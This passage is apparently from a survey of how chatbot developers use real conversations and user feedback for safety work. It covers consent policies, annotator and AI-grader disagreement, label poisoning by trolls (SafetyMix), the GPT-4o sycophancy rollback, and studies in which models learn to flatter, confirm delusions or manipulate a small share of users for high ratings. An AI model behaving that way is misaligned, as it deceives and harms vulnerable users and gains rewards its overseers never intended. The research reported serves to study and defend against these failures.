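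Differences in how often users harassed each model seem to come mostly from the people the model attracted and what they expected of it, rather than from its replies. Zeng and colleagues tested this by separating users' first messages, which no reply could have provoked, from later ones. The rate of harassment in first messages varied 36-fold between models, or about 15-fold after removing duplicate opening messages, while the rate after a reply varied about sevenfold. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating any of their rates as typical of chatbots in general, because people came to this site to test and compare models.

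In the same data, attempts to override a chatbot's rules cluster in the opening message, which suggests that the user arrived with a plan. Insults and threats build up during a conversation, so they seem to come from users who became frustrated. These may be different kinds of hostility, and a developer may want the chatbot to respond differently to each.

People also test chatbots they are fond of. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 609 conversations with Luda, a Korean chatbot that played a female college student. Users had posted screenshots of them on a fan forum. Human annotators found no sign of testing in 300 of the conversations. In the rest, users ran technical tests, raised social controversies, sexually harassed the bot, tried to extract private information or tried to "tame" it into a compliant partner. Fans probably posted the exchanges they found funniest or most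 shocking, so the high share of testing, about half, is unlikely to reflect how most people talked to Luda.

Automatic sorting of such conversations can be very inaccurate. GPT-4 matched the human label for the user's purpose only 38% of the time, and it tended to label conversations as tests when people had labeled them as ordinary chat. Using it to remove testers from organic data would also have removed many users who were just chatting.

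### How companies use conversations in 2026

Chatbot companies now have far larger collections of their own. OpenAI trains on conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google pays people to read some Gemini conversations, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company uses these suggestions to improve its models and may use conversations to update its safety classifiers.

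According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also use any conversation flagged for safety review to train classifiers that detect violations of its rules. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that flagged conversations remain available to Anthropic even when a user has opted out of training. The users most likely to trigger a safety review therefore have less control over their data than others.

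| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a user opts out | Change a setting, which covers new conversations only | Turn off the model-improvement setting | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| Type of chat left out of ordinary training | Temporary | Incognito | Temporary |
| What feedback can add after opting out | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The feedback and up to 24 hours of chats |

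Because of the feedback rule, users who have opted out of training appear in the data only through the conversations they chose to rate, which are probably the unusually good or bad ones.

Conversations from business customers are largely missing from this data. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business services, including those of companies that build their own products on its models. Anthropic has separate rules for its commercial customers. Training data from ordinary accounts may therefore contain few examples of what goes wrong when a bank or a hospital builds a chatbot for the public. Temporary chats that people use for embarrassing or painful subjects are also missing, though a bad reply may do the most harm in those conversations.

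The rules on consent have loosened over time. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using main policies dated May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' conversations by default. But Wheeler recorded that until new terms took effect on 25 September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the conversations of users who had switched the setting on. Four of the six companies also appeared to include children's conversations. A parent or guardian may now control whether conversations on a linked teenage ChatGPT account are used for training.

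Few people have probably made an informed decision about any of this. King and colleagues found that OpenAI alone spread its rules over at least six documents. California's privacy law, the strongest in the United States, gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data but does not stop companies from collecting it. In the European Union and Britain, Google relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent when it uses ordinary chats to improve its models. This legal ground lets a company use personal data for its own purposes, with safeguards, and gives people a right to object. Google does ask for consent before using audio and live video this way.

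If Google's reviewers have read a conversation, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, the company keeps data from ordinary users of Claude Code, its programming tool, for five years if they allow training and 30 days if they do not.

Outside researchers rarely see this material, but Anthropic has begun to share summaries of it. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a trial with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about how people use Claude. A Claude model answered them for about 250,000 conversations and sorted the open-ended answers into clusters. The researchers received descriptions and counts of the clusters, but not the conversations themselves. Privacy specialists at Imperial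 College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Researchers can use such summaries to decide which problems to study, but not to train a safety classifier.

### Harms that nobody provoked

Some of the worst replies go to people who are neither hostile nor testing the chatbot. Suppose a woman writes that strangers are sending her messages through car number plates, and the chatbot helps her decode them. Or suppose a lonely student says that the chatbot understands him better than his friends do, and it encourages him to stay home and talk. Both replies are polite, but the first reinforces a delusion and the second deepens the student's emotional reliance on the chatbot.

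Conversations of this kind are a tiny share of the total. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. A developer labelling messages at random would have to read about ten million to find 1,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harmful replies should be rarer still, since many of these messages may have received sensible ones. But a billion messages would still include about 100,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

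The filters used on the public collections were not built to find harms such as a chatbot agreeing with a delusion. OpenAI's filter sorted flagged LMSYS conversations into sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, and none of those categories covers that behavior. The filter flagged 863 conversations for self-harm, but those flags show only the subject, not whether the chatbot handled it well.

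BlenderBot 3's design also hid some of these failures. When the site detected that a user might intend self-harm, it sent a fixed message, so the logs do not show what the model would have written. The menu of reasons for disliking a reply had a single option for anything rude or inappropriate, so a report of dangerous encouragement would look the same as a report of an insult. A user who welcomed the encouragement would have had no reason to report it.

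Delusion and reliance may also take many messages, or many weeks, to develop. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew about 100,000 conversations from WildChat for OpenAI, and in about two-thirds of them the user wrote only one or two messages. Because WildChat required no account, its researchers could not reliably follow one person from one conversation to the next. The most sensitive conversations may also be missing, since users knew the researchers would collect what they wrote.

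OpenAI now looks for these harms more directly by having a language model check the replies in a sample of conversations for 19 kinds of failure, including poor handling of mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Sheahan and Carroll used roughly 200,000 or more real conversations for each OpenAI model they studied. They could predict many of the failure rates reasonably well from WildChat, but did not publish separate rates for these three kinds of failure.

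A model used to look for harm can also overreport it. Anthropic warned its research partners that if they asked Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it would name one even where the chatbot had behaved well, and advised them to include an answer such as "nothing notable". Emotional reliance is especially hard to judge. In the Luda conversations, even people often disagreed about whether a user was playing at romance to test or tame the bot, so a label for sincere attachment is likely to be less reliable than one for an insult.

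### Misuse too rare for a random sample

Other users want a chatbot to help them hurt someone else. A person planning to build a biological weapon might succeed with one good answer, so even one such conversation matters, but a random sample will probably not include it.

If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no example of a particular failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 / *n*. For 200,000 conversations, that limit is 0.0015%, so a service with a billion conversations could still have up to 15,000 cases.

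Summaries of conversations are no better for this purpose. Anthropic drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, because a small cluster might reveal who was in it. The same rule removes clusters formed by a handful of people trying to do something terrible. Anthropic also withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, though it shared most of its findings about the misuse they had attempted.

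Companies use classifiers to search for severe misuse across far more conversations than they could sample and label. They also keep some conversations for safety purposes even when they exclude them from training. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days, while Google keeps them for 72 hours and may have people review them to protect the public. Searching can find cases that a random sample would miss, but only if the classifier recognises them. A request that looks like ordinary laboratory work may go unnoticed, leaving the company without a warning or a training example. Developers also can't search the conversations people have with open models they download and run on their own computers.

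## Who decides that a reply was harmful

Reward models and classifiers that search conversations for misuse both learn from replies already labelled as harmful or harmless. Developers get these labels from paid annotators, the users who received the replies and, increasingly, other language models. These three sources often disagree about the same reply, so the choice of labeller partly determines what counts as harm.

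### Annotators and the majority vote

Developers commonly show each reply to three annotators and keep the label that at least two of them choose. This corrects occasional slips, but it also erases the third person's view. If a share *p* of all possible raters would call a reply unsafe, the chance that a random panel of three will do so is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three raters vote on a reply that 40% of people would find unsafe, there is a 35% chance that the majority will call it unsafe. The dataset will therefore probably record it as safe, just like a reply nobody objects to. Adding raters does not help, because the majority of a panel of 100 would almost always call it safe.

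For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to show the disagreement behind such votes. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. The conversations are recruited adversarial data from Google's collection of attempts to make LaMDA misbehave. In the part the researchers analysed most closely, 123 people in the United States each rated the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from four ethnic groups and three age groups. For each reply, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A "yes" to any question made the rating unsafe.

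The researchers removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, such as those who answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An in-house safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts then verified the label. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd voted "safe".

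The crowd was more lenient even though a single "yes" to any of 16 questions was enough to count as an objection. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying policy while the crowd reported its own reactions. The researchers picked the 350 conversations so that about half already had an unsafe label. Disagreement is probably less common in ordinary chats, where most replies are plainly harmless.

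A second part of DICES contains 990 conversations, rated by people in India and the United States. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people's answers, reproduces one of these conversations. The user says that everything is fine, and the bot replies that it is glad to hear it and that the user doesn't have to talk to it. One rater might find this considerate, while another might think the bot is pushing away someone who could be in distress.

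A majority vote can also overrule an entire group. The 104 raters whose work the researchers kept included 22 Latinx people. If all 22 had found a reply unsafe and nobody else had, the vote would have been 82 to 22 for "safe".

It is harder to tell how much such groups really differ. White raters were the most likely to give the same answer as one another, but Latinx raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance. The correction matters because two people who each answer "safe" 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of replies without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, is

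κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of only 0.20 for panels of three drawn from the 350-conversation part of DICES.

### Likes and flags from users

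Users know things annotators can't, such as whether a joke hurt or whether advice suited their situation, but they seldom report them. On the BlenderBot 3 site, Xu and colleagues found that only 31% of users gave any feedback. Users liked 2.26% of the bot's messages and flagged 0.10% as inappropriate. To check this feedback, the researchers had crowdworkers rate some of the same replies as good or bad, with three votes per reply.

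| User's feedback | Share of bot messages | Rated good by crowdworkers | In standard conversations | In hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 2.26% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | about 95% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Nonsensical | 1.04% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Inappropriate | 0.10% | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Off topic | 0.85% | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

When a reply is flagged as "inappropriate", the chance that crowdworkers will call it bad rises from 17.5% to 54.2%. But a developer who treated every flag as correct would mark as bad many replies that crowdworkers considered good. The share of flagged replies that are truly inappropriate could be lower than 54.2%, because crowdworkers may have called some of them bad for other reasons, such as making no sense.

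The crowdworkers' verdict does not prove the users wrong. The site's filter had already blocked the most obvious offences, which probably left borderline replies on which people tend to disagree. A remark can also offend the person it was addressed to but seem harmless to three strangers. Other flags are false, including some that users give on purpose.

Users also flag few of the unsafe replies in the logs, only about 4% even if every flagged reply that crowdworkers rated bad was unsafe.

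In hostile conversations, the quality of users' feedback fell less than the quality of their messages. Crowdworkers rated 75% of users' messages good in standard conversations and 47% in hostile ones, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 11 points for liked replies and six for replies flagged inappropriate. Many people who insulted the bot apparently still rated it honestly. Their flags were less informative, though. In hostile conversations, a reply flagged inappropriate was 27 points less likely to be rated good than one without feedback, compared with 41 points in standard conversations.

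### A quarter of the labels, a better reward model

To find out how useful the two kinds of label are for training, Xu and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a message was good or bad. They tested the models only on messages that all three crowdworkers agreed on. They also measured how accurately each model separated safe messages from unsafe ones.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on good and bad | Accuracy on safety |
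|---|---|---|
| Users' feedback (94,428 labels) | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' feedback, denoised | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Annotators (22,928 labels) | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Annotators and denoised users' feedback | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Annotators, users' feedback and existing safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Denoising, which discards feedback from users who often contradict the model's predictions, helped only slightly. The annotators' labels gave much better results with about a quarter as many examples. On separate validation data, 1,931 annotated examples gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 80.7% from about 80,000 user labels. Adding user labels to those annotated examples raised accuracy to 83.8%, but adding them to about 7,700 annotated examples made almost no difference.

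The comparison somewhat exaggerates the annotators' advantage. Crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test, so a model trained on their labels had learned the standard used to score it. Each annotated label also typically combines three people's judgments, so the 22,928 labels represent nearly 69,000 judgments.

Users' feedback also helped determine which messages the annotators read. About 42% of the annotated messages were replies that users had already rated, including every reply they had flagged as inappropriate. A random sample of the same size would have contained far fewer bad replies. Users' flags may therefore be more useful for choosing what annotators check than as labels.

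The safety scores need more caution. They come from messages that crowdworkers wrote for *Build it Break it Fix it* without trying to fool a classifier. If the test portion has that collection's usual mix of nine safe messages to each offensive one, a model that never flagged anything would score 90%, and the annotators' 90.4% would be barely better than no safety check. The 98.2% is a real improvement, but the added safety datasets included training messages from the same collection. It shows that the model learned to recognise that kind of offence, but is weak evidence of how well it recognises unsafe replies in organic conversations.

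### Reading the user's next message

Most users ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but many write another message, which may show what they thought of the reply. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried to extract labels from these messages in the BlenderBot 3 data. One rule labeled a bot message good if the user replied at all, and another did so only if the user's reply sounded joyful and had at least five words. For each rule, they trained a classifier to predict the label, had the bot write 20 possible replies and selected the one the classifier scored highest.

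The choice of rule changed the bot's behaviour considerably. Before selection, 17% of its replies were controversial and 9% unfriendly. Selecting for any user response raised those figures to 24.5% and 12.5%, possibly because provoked users write back to argue. Selecting for joy lowered them to 8.5% and 6%. Crowdworkers preferred the replies chosen for joy to the original ones, but did not prefer those chosen to get a response.

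A user's joy is still a poor label for the most serious harms. Someone whose delusion the chatbot has confirmed may be delighted, and a man who has just lost his job may not sound joyful even after an excellent reply. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding controversy could discourage discussion of serious subjects.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied more explicit reactions in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, such as praise, corrections and rephrased requests. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of users' later messages. Two of the researchers agreed well on whether a message contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

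Praise was a particularly risky signal. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers saw users praise the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would reward some of the failures that safety training is meant to remove. The researchers trained two models towards praised replies and away from criticised ones, with mixed results, and one model got worse on a test made from difficult real requests.

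Some signals require no message. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbots' replies. With these recordings, a reward model predicted which replies people preferred with 64% accuracy, up from 55% without them. However, people can prefer a harmful reply. Also, few members of the public would agree to be watched through a webcam while they chat.

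### AI graders

A language model can do the labelling. The developer gives it a conversation, a definition of harm and a list of possible labels, and the model picks one of the labels. These AI graders are cheap enough to read far more conversations than any team of annotators could, and OpenAI's search for 19 kinds of failure relies on one.

Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its labels with people's. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio chatbots refuse harmful requests, reports this comparison for 500 replies. People and the grader agreed that 271 were safe and 183 unsafe. The grader flagged 43 replies that people considered safe and missed three that they considered unsafe. Agreement was therefore 90.8%, with a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would accept.

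The same grader could still be almost useless on organic data. It caught 98% of the unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. If 1% of 10,000 replies were unsafe, those rates would produce 98 correct flags and about 1,400 false alarms. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because the grader made its mistakes by reacting to a reply's topic, and most ordinary chats don't touch on dangerous topics. But a developer can't learn the false-alarm rate for ordinary conversations from a sample full of attacks.

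Agreement varies with the task. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's labels, and kappa was 0.64. *IndicSafe* attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67, which is weak support for that explanation.

A high raw percentage can be misleading here too. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six graders the same replies in English and five other languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, one grader's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. It gave nearly every reply the same verdict, so its consistency meant little. Another grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the advice unsafe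 on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. The graders agreed more closely about violence. Clearer instructions might settle a disagreement over whether chatbots should give financial advice, but the developer would first have to decide the policy.

Graders also respond to wording that has nothing to do with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 graders two copies of the same reply, one beginning with an apology. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer. Graders probably associate apologies with safety, even when a harmful answer follows, because chatbots often apologise when they refuse harmful requests. In a more realistic comparison of replies from different models, an added apology changed a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the replies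 changed it by up to 29.

Combining several graders reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Graders that agreed more with people did not reliably make fewer of these errors, so comparing a grader with human labels may not reveal the problem. The graders in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by an apology.

Recent models still have difficulty identifying subtle harms. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models as graders on 2,123 conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, which users had posted on Reddit. The graders had to choose among eight kinds of harm and "no harm". The best grader chose correctly 86% of the time and the worst 26%. Graders wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations. In one of these, some graders mistook role-play for physical aggression. The grader with the 3% rate classified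 only about half of all conversations correctly. Every grader was right less than 80% of the time when it labelled a conversation as manipulation.

Even these figures may overstate the graders' accuracy. One person labelled the conversations, then revised the labels after comparing them with the graders' most common answers. The test also included only conversations that at least four of six language models had already flagged, so it can't reveal harms that most models overlook. The results also depend on how harm is defined. Sexual content makes up nearly half of the dataset, and the instructions count it as harmful even when the user enjoyed it, though many adult Replika users would presumably disagree.

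For some harms, graders are best compared with specialists. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which deals with replies to people who show signs of psychosis, favours checking graders against clinicians. It describes an earlier study in which AI graders and people agreed very little about mental health conversations, and suggests that a ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may have caused the disagreement.

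Omar and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether an AI grader can replace a human annotator. They repeatedly draw panels of three human labels per reply, swap one label for the grader's and measure how much agreement changes. The grader passes if they can be 95% confident that the swap does not increase disagreement by more than a tenth. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, graders passed in only 95 of 201 combinations, even with the instructions that worked best for each. About 100 replies were often enough to reach a decision, so a developer could feasibly repeat the test for each new task.

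Four AI graders passed the test on the 350 DICES conversations when the researchers drew panels from all the raters. The researchers then repeated the test for each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters. After correcting for chance, Aroyo and colleagues had found that Latinx raters agreed with one another more than any other group did, so the failures are unlikely to be just noise in the human labels.

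## When users' feedback teaches the wrong lesson

A troll can spoil a chatbot's training without writing anything offensive, for example by marking an insult as safe. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark for measuring the damage and comparing ways to limit it.

SafetyMix simulates users who each contribute about ten messages and label them safe or unsafe. The messages come from the *Build it Break it Fix it* collection, so the researchers already knew the correct labels. They described each kind of user with a label-flip matrix, which gives the chance of each label for each kind of message:

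| | Marked safe | Marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe message | 1 − *a* | *a* |
| Unsafe message | *b* | 1 − *b* |

Helpers label everything correctly, so *a* and *b* are both zero for them. There are also six kinds of troll, some of whom send "hard" messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier.

| User | Messages | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.8 |
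| Master troll | Hard | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | 1 | 0 |
| Gaslight troll | Hard, all unsafe | – | 1 |

Lazy trolls pick a random label 80% of the time and are right in half of those cases, so their rate is 0.4.

Each experiment used only 200 training messages, to keep the task difficult. Half came from helpers and half from one kind of troll. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, weighting the safe and unsafe classes equally, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have an error rate of 50%. After training on helpers alone, the error rate was 4%. With ordinary trolls included, about 40% of the training labels were false, and the error rate rose to 31%.

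### Judging the message or the user

The simplest defence in the study, per-example removal, has four steps:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a classifier on the rest and have it predict labels for the part set aside. Repeat this for every part.
3. Remove each message for which the prediction and the user's label disagree.
4. Train the final classifier on the remaining messages.

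A classifier that had trained on a false label might simply repeat it, so no classifier checks its own training messages.

Per-user removal uses the same predictions but discards everything a user sent if that user's share of disagreements exceeds a threshold. The combined method first discards the worst users' data this way, then applies per-example removal to everyone else's.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, in which a user's record raises or lowers the score of each message:

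score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

Trust in a message is the probability the classifier assigns to the user's label. The developer sets α between 0 and 1 and discards messages that score below a cutoff.

Suppose a user marks a message as safe, and the classifier gives it a 30% chance of being unsafe. Trust in the message is 0.7. The user's four other messages have trust values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. If α is 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. With a cutoff of 0.5, the developer discards the message, though it would have passed on its own. If the other messages had averaged 0.9, the score would have been 0.8. At α = 1 the user's record has no effect, and the method is the same as per-example removal. (The paper says this happens at α = 0, but its formula implies 1.)

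The table gives the final classifier's error rate for each method. "Perfect" means the researchers used the known correct labels to remove all the troll data.

| Users mixed with helpers | No defence | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
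| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues found that per-user removal never beat per-example removal, but combining the two did much better than either alone. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that methods that consider the user work best. An ordinary troll labels a fifth of his messages correctly, so removing him also discards some good labels. With only ten messages per user, an honest person can also look like a troll by chance.

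### Why gaslight trolls defeat the filters

Gaslight trolls send only subtly unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. Every defence in the table made the classifier worse in this case. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data has no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A classifier trained on this data learns that subtle abuse is safe, so when it is used to check the labels, it tends to confirm the false ones. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the messages it discarded were correctly labelled.

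Per-user removal had the highest error rate in the table, even though on average it caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and discarded none of the helpers'. The paper does not explain why.

A developer can easily create gaslight trolls by treating every unreported message as acceptable, because any user who writes subtle abuse and reports nothing then has the same effect as one.

Ju and colleagues faced this situation when they tested their approach on real conversations from BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 527 user messages from 81 conversations. The researchers tested only two methods of finding the bad ones, per-example removal and the soft score. For several values of α, the soft score was more accurate, which suggests that people who send one bad message often send others.

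The test was easier than SafetyMix because the researchers used an existing safety classifier trained on other data, which the BlenderBot 3 users could not have corrupted. They also looked for bad messages rather than false feedback, and did not train a new classifier on the cleaned data. The result supports using a person's record to find abuse, but it does not show that the combined method would protect a real chatbot from false labels.

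### Sincere ratings that reward harm

Honest user ratings can still teach a chatbot to do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

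The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report the effect of the ratings alone, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. In a small trial, the company compared models by users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new version. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the trial results. It has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when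 trial results look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Meta measured the effect of a similar reward more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving these predictions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the heaviest weight increased hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell.

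Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so training on hearts rewarded goodbyes. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. That could matter to someone in distress, who may need a question more than a goodbye.

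### How users rate conversations that mislead them

Ratings from Claude users show a similar conflict. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations, and in others wrote messages to partners or relatives that users apparently sent word for word. Anthropic, which led the study, estimates that a severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations during a week in December 2025.

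The researchers also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgments, and many of these users expressed regret. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, so the developer would not see the problem in their ratings.

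This does not prove that the harmful content caused the thumbs-ups. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers could not know how the same person would have rated a better conversation. People who confide in a chatbot may also rate more generously in general. Still, a developer who rewarded every thumbs-up would reward many of these conversations.

A reward model trained on broader goals may not share this bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited these kinds of harmful replies, generated up to 32 replies to each and had the reward model choose the best. It chose harmful replies about as often as random selection would have. Such a reward model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not correct it either.

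A small minority of users may be enough to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rated the chatbot highly for encouraging them, yet it learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could earn high ratings from both groups because details in the conversations distinguished them.

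The harmful models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which did not include users like these. Another language model played the users and gave the ratings, so the experiment shows that such targeting is possible, but not how often real users' ratings would cause it.

### Deliberate poisoning

Users can also corrupt training on purpose, as trolls did with Tay. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious users can make a chatbot more toxic if its developer regularly retrains it on recent conversations. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's feedback can change what a model tells everyone else. Neither study shows how often this happens to public chatbots.

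Liu and colleagues found that some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M also used praise as a tactic within a conversation, to encourage the model to carry out harmful requests.

### What the defences cost in honest data

Developers can wait before training on user feedback. Shuster and colleagues designed BlenderBot 3 to learn in large batches rather than update during use, which left time to inspect the data. Waiting doesn't discard any honest feedback, but it helps only if someone finds the false labels.

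Independent annotators can find some of the misleading ratings. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers recheck about 9,600 of the roughly 107,000 ratings that BlenderBot 3 users gave during the study period. A developer who kept only the rechecked ratings would lose the other 91%, many of them honest. That loss may be acceptable, because users' ratings added little to the reward model once it had enough labels from annotators.

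Automatic filters are cheaper, but they can discard a lot of good data. In SafetyMix's experiment with ordinary trolls, about 80 of the 200 training labels were false and 120 were correct. The following estimates combine those numbers with the precision and recall that Ju and colleagues report for each filter.

| Defence | False labels left | Correct labels lost | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 31% |
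| Per-example removal | 26 | 41 | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 25 | 27 | 23% |
| Combined method | 14 | 57 | 12% |
| Soft score | 4 | 70 | 15% |

The combined method gave the best classifier even though it removed nearly half of the correct labels. The soft score left the fewest false labels but lost so many correct ones that its final error was higher. Per-example removal produced a better classifier than per-user removal despite losing more correct labels and leaving about as many false ones, so evidently it matters which labels remain as well as how many.

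When there were no trolls, the combined method raised the error from 4% to 5%. This increase is small, but half of SafetyMix's users are trolls, probably a much larger share than most chatbots have. If trolls are rare, a developer who filters could end up with a slightly higher error and little benefit.

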